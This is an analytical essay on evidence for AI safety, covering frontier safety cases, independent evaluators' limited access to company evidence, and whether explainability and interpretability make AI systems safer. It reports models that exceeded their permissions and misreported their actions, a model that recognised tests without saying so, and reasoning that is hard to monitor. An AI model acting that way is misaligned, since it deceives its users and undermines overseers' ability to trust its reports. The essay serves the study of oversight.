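OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it did only what it had permission to do, and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. For example, if a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and it also deletes files elsewhere, it has exceeded its permission. If it then says that it only tidied the folder, it has also failed to report its actions, and the user may not find out until she needs the files.

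OpenAI did not need to know why the model behaved like this to withhold it. One clear failure on an important test is enough to refute a claim that a model is safe, but a model that passes may still behave worse in other circumstances. Developers therefore usually need to understand a model better to release it than to withhold it. The failure to report actions is also a problem for safety evidence in general, because people who oversee agents often rely on the agents' own reports.

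Comparing a new model with the previous one is convenient because the developer doesn't have to agree with anyone on an acceptable level of risk. But the comparison shows only whether safety has improved or worsened. If the previous model was unsafe, a slightly safer one may still be unsafe, and if the new model can do more, the same rate of misbehaviour may cause more harm.

### Do frontier safety cases follow the method?

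Interest in safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, has grown since 2024. Buhl and colleagues sketch one, only as an illustration. Its objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. It argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. Experts would define the dangerous capabilities, and tests would show that the model lacks them. Testing could not confirm such a small probability directly, so the safety case would depend almost entirely on the argument.

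This argument fails once a model has dangerous capabilities. Its developer would then have to argue that safeguards are effective, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Faithful evidence about the model's reasoning would be especially valuable for the second argument, because it concerns what the model tends to do when nobody is testing it.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that frontier safety cases share the method's name but depart from much of its practice. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and keep revising it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. Frontier safety cases mostly focus on whether a developer can find anything wrong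 with a model that already exists. A full safety case for a language model might also record why the developer changed the training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, or why it accepted a design whose reasoning is harder to read.

They also criticise how people construct the arguments. One published template uses evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but leaves out the argument that should connect the two. A failed attack in a test might mean that the model can't carry it out or that the testers gave it poor tools, and without an argument, nobody has to say which. If a safety case only confirms a decision that a company has already made, safety engineers call it "paper safety".

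Shortly before this critique appeared, Lee and colleagues took the opposing view that established safety cases are not sufficient for AI. They argue that such cases assume that engineers specify a system's behaviour in advance and that the same input produces the same output. A language model's developers discover many of its capabilities only after training, and they often have no agreed right answer to test the model against. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. These are good reasons to rely more on tests and comparisons than an aircraft engineer would.

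But they don't justify leaving a model's development out of its safety case. If new capabilities can appear after training, the developer has more reason to start the case early and keep revising it, and Lee and colleagues themselves want developers to update safety cases continuously. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the established method can carry over. Most of Buhl and colleagues' examples concern deployment, but they acknowledge that companies in some industries begin a safety case before they build the system.

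### Who can check the evidence?

Whichever method a developer follows, much of its evidence is confidential, so outsiders depend on the few people who have seen it. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company presents its arguments about how dangerous its models are.

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, along with other materials. In March, METR (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a February report on the risks of automating AI research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the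 way it framed its questions. The report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Without METR's review, outsiders would have had trouble judging whether that evidence justified the conclusion.

The terms of these reviews favoured Anthropic. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company could veto publication or redact any part of their work. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions while it reviewed their work. But they worked only from the company's internal report, so they could check the report's reasoning more easily than its facts.

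Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Outside evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise in frontier models and hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

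METR used greater access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find the faults in one model before the next one arrives. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR could see between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and let METR interview its researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

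Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main calculation gave a factor of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 reflecting uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

Access to the private documents changed what the public learned. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report added that the company might plausibly exceed that factor. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already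 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions about the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to indicate where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

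Anthropic justifies the redactions partly on safety grounds. If the details show how to speed up AI research, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason justified any particular redaction.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by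 11 December, because his committee has to judge the risks to the country.

The reason Anthropic gave does not answer Byrne's request well, because competitors would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless someone leaked it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, and members of Parliament may lack the expertise to judge the technical evidence. A second team of evaluators with the same access as METR would be better able to check the technical reasoning. But Anthropic selects its evaluators and sets the terms of their access, while it has no say in who sits on the committee.

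Government testers could combine expertise with independence from the company. In a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a Foreign Office minister stated that the UK's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". But the institute needs developers' cooperation to do this. According to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. A government can't promise the public that every model has passed a test if developers can refuse one.

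## Whether explainability makes AI systems safer

Full access to a model does an evaluator little good if she can't make sense of what she finds. Researchers in explainable AI make a similar point about everyone who has a stake in a system. Pieced together from Langer and colleagues and Kästner and Crook, their argument runs like this:

1. Each party has a safety standard, which a system must satisfy before that party will call it safe.
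2. To make a system meet the standard, or to know that it does, someone has to understand the system.
3. Explanations provide that understanding.
4. People act on what they have understood, for example by repairing the system, restricting its use or refusing to buy it.
5. Therefore, explanations make AI systems safer.

The argument supports requiring every AI system to be explainable only if "has to" in the premise about understanding is read strictly. If understanding merely helps, the argument supports only the view that explanations are worth having. Critics usually attack the strict reading, and their objections are much weaker against the milder one.

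An explanation can't show whether a system meets a safety standard that nobody has stated, and the developer of a general-purpose model may never have said what level of risk it accepts.

### Knowing that a system is safe and making it safe

Langer and colleagues propose a model in which an explainability method gives a person information, she comes to understand something from it, and her understanding affects how well the system serves her need. The situation influences the last two steps. A doctor with thirty seconds will learn less from a heat map than a doctor with an hour, and either may need to understand more when more is at stake.

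The model can help find out why an explanation failed. Suppose the X-ray company gives doctors heat maps, but the doctors still accept the network's mistakes. The company could ask them to predict which images the network will get wrong. If they can't, they haven't understood the network, perhaps because heat maps contain the wrong kind of information. If they can, but patients still come to harm, better explanations won't help, and the company or the hospital has to change something else.

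Langer and colleagues also distinguish two sides of satisfying a need. The "substantial" side is satisfied when the system has the property someone wants, such as fairness, and the "epistemic" side when that person can tell whether the system has it. They hold that explanations can contribute to the epistemic side of every need, but not always to the substantial side. For example, if an explanation shows a regulator that a system breaks an ethical rule, it satisfies the epistemic side of her need but doesn't make the system follow the rule.

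How much understanding an AI system helps to meet a person's need depends on the need. The link is very close for a user's autonomy, because a doctor who understands a recommendation is freer to decide for herself. But understanding can also reduce trust, since someone who learns how a system fails may trust it less.

Safety falls somewhere between these cases. On Habli's definition, it concerns the risk from using a system, and people can reduce that risk by changing how they use the system, even if the network itself stays the same. A doctor who learns that the network misses pneumonia in images without the printed mark can stop relying on it before anyone retrains it.

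An explanation can reveal a fault in an AI system, but someone still has to act on it before the system becomes safer. The argument for explainability is therefore weaker for safety than for knowledge. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 hospitals each have a network with a hidden fault. An explanation method reveals a real clue to the fault at 70 of them. Staff interpret the clue correctly at 42 of those, and at 21 of the 42, someone with the authority to repair or withdraw the network does so. Staff at 42 hospitals have then learned of the fault, but explanations have made only 21 hospitals safer. The number of hospitals made safer this way can never exceed the number where staff learned of the fault, because staff have to learn of it from the explanation before anyone can act on it.

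### Does safety require an account of the whole model?

Kästner and Crook think that most research in explainable AI isn't ambitious enough. In what they call its "divide-and-conquer" approach, researchers develop many methods and match each one to a particular person and situation. They accept that this works for narrow questions, but object that the answers remain unconnected, so even a large collection of them doesn't explain how the model works or allow anyone to predict what it will do in new circumstances. The danger comes from new circumstances because nobody can test every possible input. They conclude that safety needs an account of the model's "functional organisation", meaning what its parts do and how they work together.

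CLIP, which took an apple for a phone once someone had stuck the word "phone" on it, is their main illustration. Suppose an airport used a similar model with a camera, and an engineer wanted to know whether a gun with a paper tag reading "umbrella" would get past it. She has three explanations of the mistake with the apple:

- A heat map shows that the label mattered. The model might have reacted to the word, to the white rectangle, or to the fact that the paper hid part of the fruit.
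- A counterfactual explanation says that the model would have answered "apple" without the label. This leaves the same three possibilities open.
- The account of CLIP's internal units says that some of them respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. It implies that a blank label would do little, that other words would cause other mistakes, and that the gun might well pass as an umbrella.

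Only the last explanation answers her question. But an engineer who suspected the writing was the cause could have reached the same answer by trying a blank label and a few different words, without looking inside the model. The internal account was valuable mainly because people learned from it what to try. Knowing the cause doesn't remove the weakness, so the airport would still need another model or another check.

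Kästner and Crook's most detailed example shows how much work such an account takes. Chris Olah and colleagues, writing in the online journal Distill, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron, one of the network's simple units, and sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families. Some neurons responded to curves. By tracing their connections backwards, the researchers found that earlier neurons detect short line segments, which later neurons combine into lines and then curves. This circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

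The researchers then tried to prove themselves wrong. The neurons might have recognised particular curved objects rather than curves in general, so the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons responded to those too. Finally, the researchers set the connection strengths of a new network by hand, following their description, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that a mistaken description would probably have failed.

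Research on curve detectors provides excellent evidence about how a neural network detects curves. But curve detectors are harmless, and the idea that explaining one circuit can lead to making a whole system safe is still a projection.

Kästner and Crook answer six objections, three of which bear directly on safety. One is that nobody can examine the 175 billion parameters of a model like GPT-3 one at a time. They reply that researchers look for patterns, which often recur in many places, and that programs can do part of the searching. They add that an explanation can be useful without describing individual parameters.

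Another objection is that developers release new models faster than researchers can explain the old ones. Kästner and Crook expect findings to carry over from one model to the next, because developers increasingly use similar designs, and networks that do the same task well tend to develop similar structures. They also suggest that a slow requirement could be good because it would give political institutions time to react. However, that argument supports any requirement that delays a product, such as a long clinical trial, and not explainability in particular.

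The third objection is that a model's effects depend on the society around it. The paper concedes that understanding a model won't be enough to predict exactly what happens when people use it in a particular place. But it maintains that this understanding generalises better than a set of separate explanations and helps people to intervene later.

Their reply about scale undermines their larger claim. If a partial and fairly abstract account brings most of the benefit, then safety requires an account of only the parts of the model that matter to the danger in question. For the airport, that would mean explaining how the model treats writing, but perhaps not how it treats curves. This thesis is more modest, but it sets a requirement that researchers have some chance of meeting.

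### Can testing replace understanding?

Several philosophers argue that people don't need to understand a system to rely on it. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) sets out four of their arguments and replies to each.

Durán and Jongsma start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing a network's diagnosis because the network is usually right, even if nobody can say why. They add that explanations couldn't help, because an explanation such as a heat map is the output of another program. A doctor would need a reason to trust that program, then a reason to trust whatever supports that reason, and so on without end.

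Buijsman replies that the regress stops early, because engineers usually know how an explanation program works and can often check its output. For instance, a counterfactual explanation is a claim that a certain change to the input would alter the result, which anyone can test by making the change. This reply succeeds against the regress but doesn't address reliabilism itself, which Buijsman leaves open.

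Robbins argues that requiring explanations of high-stakes decisions would make machine learning redundant. To judge whether a model decided for good reasons, a person has to know what the good reasons are, and then she could write them into an ordinary program. Buijsman replies convincingly that people can judge things they can't write rules for. A driving instructor can tell that a pupil braked for the wrong reason, although no instructor could write down everything that good driving involves.

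Krishnan argues that most of the purposes explanations are supposed to serve can be achieved by other means. To look for discrimination, an auditor can compare outcomes between groups and examine the training data. When a doctor and a network reach different conclusions, it may be enough to know which features of the case each used. Buijsman thinks this is not enough. Two doctors who considered the same symptoms and disagreed would ask for each other's reasons, because a list of symptoms doesn't show who weighed them badly. Similarly, a program that detects unusual cases can show that a patient differs from those in the training data, but not whether the network's conclusion about her is reasonable.

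Buijsman concedes that it is partly an empirical question whether people notice more mistakes when they know a model's reasons. The experiments on wrong advice described earlier suggest that users often don't notice more. His reply therefore works better for engineers, who can follow up a reason with an experiment, than for a doctor who has a patient waiting and little time to check.

Alex John London uses examples from medicine to argue that careful trials are a better guide than theories, for both drugs and algorithms. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In other cases, doctors chose treatments because they expected them to work in theory, and the treatments harmed patients.

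Buijsman objects that a diagnostic network is more like the doctor who chooses a drug than like the drug itself. The doctor can give reasons for prescribing aspirin, such as its success in patients with similar symptoms, even if she can't explain its chemistry. But a hospital could give the same kind of reason for using an opaque network. The drug case still refutes the strict claim that safety always requires understanding the mechanism, but it leaves open whether we can learn as much about a network from a trial as we can about a drug.

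There are three reasons to think that testing an AI system often reveals less than a drug trial does. First, aspirin stays the same from year to year, while a developer may retrain a model every few months. Second, human bodies are broadly alike from one hospital to the next, but a network can depend on a local detail, such as a letter printed in the corner of an image. Third, a language model may behave better if it recognises a test, which a drug cannot do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that before its release Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers found this with the kind of tool that was also used on Opus 4.8, and checked the results with other methods.

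Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A company therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a certain mistake to be 95% confident that the system makes it in fewer than one case in 10,000, and about 3 million tests for one case in a million. Even then, the result holds only for cases like those in the tests.

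Testing can be enough when failures are common or mild, conditions stay the same and the system doesn't react to being tested. A hospital that uses a fixed network to sort routine scans, and has a doctor read all of them later, may need little beyond testing. The case for understanding how a system works is much stronger when the failure that matters is rare and disastrous, or when nobody can predict next year's inputs.

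### Readable models instead of explanations

Cynthia Rudin, who recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions, rejects the premise that explanations provide understanding. In a 2019 paper that Kästner and Crook quote, she wrote that methods for explaining opaque models "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing".

*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that she also worries about how explanation methods affect developers. An opaque model often performs reasonably well with little effort. Once its developer has attached an explanation method, the product looks well designed, and nobody asks whether the developer chose sensible inputs.

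But people can't always understand a model with a simple form. Buszydlik and colleagues studied a model with 315 input features that the city of Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. They point out that even a simple formula with that many features would baffle most of the people it was applied to. There are 49,455 ways to pair 315 features, and some of the unfairness in Rotterdam involved combinations of about five. A readable model may also be less accurate, as the best readable one was for the patients on ventilators.

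Rudin's advice to use readable models should be the default where a short model performs about as well as an opaque one. A company that wants to use an opaque model to score loans should have to show that it tried a readable one and what it would lose by using it. Chatbots have no readable alternative, so anyone who wants to understand one has to study the opaque model.

### Is mechanistic interpretability a good investment?

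Researchers also disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability is worth the effort. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that it mostly isn't. They compare large models to the weather, another complex system, which meteorologists forecast without tracking molecules. They also argue that a model's parameters can fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph at a time. A summary that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

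They also criticise the field's record. In a 2020 study, one kind of heat map failed the scrambling test, barely changing when researchers randomised parts of the network. This result also counts against Buijsman's view that heat maps correctly represent part of a model's behaviour. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying one ability of a 70-billion-parameter model, but their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers said they would give lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests.

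Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks have fewer neurons than concepts to represent and therefore store unrelated concepts in the same neurons, so they built sparse autoencoders to separate them.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped study InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed unreadable. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and extends the claim to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. In a companion paper, *Neurons as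 an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers can describe such neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

Other teams have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoders at describing a model's activity with few active parts. In an Anthropic post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. Both times it was adding the name "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

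These findings address the point about cats and cars, but not the one about size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata, measures how many neurons 23 models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises about twentyfold. A person can understand every neuron and still miss what two of them do in combination, and the number of neurons to check grows with every generation of models.

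For safety, it is more useful to compare internal methods with simpler ones on the same task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports mixed results. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The most important result for safety concerns "unlearning", in which a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead, so a developer who relied on the model's answers might have concluded that it was gone.

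Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the researchers' tool than without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. In the earlier AuditBench result, however, internal tools helped mainly with the easier models. The AI Frontiers essay describes the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent", which was harsh in 2025 and is wrong now, although nothing so far suggests that internal methods should replace ordinary tests.

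The essay's advice to start from patterns across many neurons and work down only where necessary has held up better than its verdict. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also studies models at several levels of abstraction.

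A team that pursued a full account for years now expects partial accounts to do more for safety in the near term, as the modest version of Kästner and Crook's thesis would predict. That change isn't evidence that a full account is impossible. The two positions were also closer than the papers' titles suggest, because Kästner and Crook count the essay's preferred approach as a form of mechanistic interpretability.

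Lindsey argues that methods for examining models' internal activity are becoming more urgent because models may be writing down less of what they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If so, monitoring their written reasoning will reveal less, and even an unreliable view of their internal activity will become more valuable.

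### Explanations that make things worse

A bad explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation, although the argument in premises treats a failed explanation as harmless. Buszydlik and colleagues warn that an explanation may look reasonable without reflecting what the model does, and so lead people to trust the model without good reason. Even accurate explanations carry some of this risk. The AI Frontiers essay quotes the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining encourages learners to look for general patterns, which may lead them to overlook exceptions.

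The explanation method revealed nothing at 30 of the 100 hospitals. Suppose 12 of those had planned to test the network on their own patients' images, which would have exposed the fault, but cancelled the test because the heat maps looked fine. If none of the 21 hospitals that fixed their network would have found the fault otherwise, the net gain falls from 21 hospitals to 9. With a somewhat worse method, or more cancelled tests, explanations would do more harm than good. The obvious precaution is to test the network even when the explanations reveal no fault.

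Attackers can also learn from explanations, as the smuggler did from the luggage scanner's, and they can learn more from deeper ones. An attacker who has heard only that the word "phone" made CLIP misclassify an apple knows one trick, but one who knows that CLIP's units respond to written names can invent a new trick for every object. The account that Kästner and Crook value for its predictions is therefore also the most useful one to an attacker. Whether it improves safety depends on whether defenders get it first and can address the weakness.

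### A machine that everyone understands

Pupils using a circular saw in a school workshop understand completely how it works. A motor turns a blade that cuts whatever touches it, and they can predict what it would do to a finger. The saw is still dangerous, and explaining it further would not help. A guard over the blade would make it safer, as would a rule that nobody uses the saw alone.

The saw shows that understanding isn't enough for safety, and aspirin shows that it isn't always necessary. Rotterdam's fraud model is a case similar to the saw, although the danger was unfair treatment rather than injury. The city periodically re-examines recipients of a form of long-term social assistance, and the model helped choose which ones. In 2019 it prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations. Journalists later found that it was biased against vulnerable groups. Rotterdam stopped using it in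 2021.

Buszydlik and colleagues mapped the people and procedures around the model and identified five ways the whole system could become unsafe. For each, they considered the most that explanations could have done.

| Hazard | What explanations could do |
|---|---|
| The model uses poor or biased data | Prompt officials to question the data, but not decide which features are legitimate |
| Staff misinterpret the model's results | Help them to see what drives a result |
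| People don't know that a model selected them | Nothing, until the city tells them |
| People complain late or not at all | Show them what they could do to change the result |
| The model selects the same people again after they were cleared | Nothing useful; the city needs a rule against it |

Explanations could reasonably have reduced two of the five hazards, the misinterpreted results and the late complaints, but even there their practical value was doubtful. Some of the counterfactual explanations the researchers generated for the model required changes to as many as 70 features, too many to help someone who wants to keep her benefits. The researchers also conclude that several major hazards would have remained even if the city had used a readable model.

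"Two out of five" doesn't measure how much risk explanations remove, because the researchers worked from documents, described what could have gone wrong and didn't estimate how often each hazard would have led to harm. A different analyst might also have divided the hazards differently. Still, the Rotterdam case shows that people don't always act on what they could know. The city had developed tools to check whether its model treated groups unequally, but the people operating the model never used them.

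### What researchers have measured

The most direct support for the argument would be a study in which people with explanations caused or suffered less harm than people without them. Langer and colleagues list papers for each need and sort these papers by whether they tested their claims and what they found. All seven papers listed for safety appear to be in the group reporting no empirical investigation. One of them is a paper by Krishnan whose title begins *Against interpretability*.

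The claim that explainability makes AI systems safer may be true despite the lack of tests, but the results for needs that researchers did test are a reason for caution. For trust, the table lists two papers with positive evidence, three with mixed results and six with inconclusive results. Trust is also much easier to measure than safety, since a researcher can ask people about it or watch whether they accept advice.

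More recent reviews haven't closed the gap. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still lists safety as a benefit because explanations can reveal behaviour that breaks safety requirements and so let people correct it. It repeats the earlier argument as premises, with two citations. The argument is plausible, but "can" is true both of a method that nearly always reveals such behaviour and of one that has done so once.

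Most explainable AI papers, not only those about safety, don't test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only 0.7% of the more than 18,000 papers found in a search did so. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences found a much higher share, one in five, so the figure depends heavily on which papers one counts. Both figures are a concern because the argument that explainability makes AI systems safer depends on people understanding the explanations.

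Experiments on debugging and auditing have improved the evidence since Langer and colleagues wrote. They mostly measure whether people or AI agents find a fault that researchers have planted, so they provide evidence about recognizing that a system is unsafe. The experiments on wrong advice come closer to measuring harm, because a missed diagnosis can injure a patient, but they used hypothetical patients.

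This is partly because serious harm is rare, which makes it expensive to study. Suppose a hospital network harms 1% of patients through wrong results, and good explanations would cut this to 0.8%. Researchers would need about 35,000 patients with explanations and another 35,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Drug companies run trials of that size when a product depends on it, but the developer of an explanation method has little reason to pay for one while customers and regulators accept the method without it.
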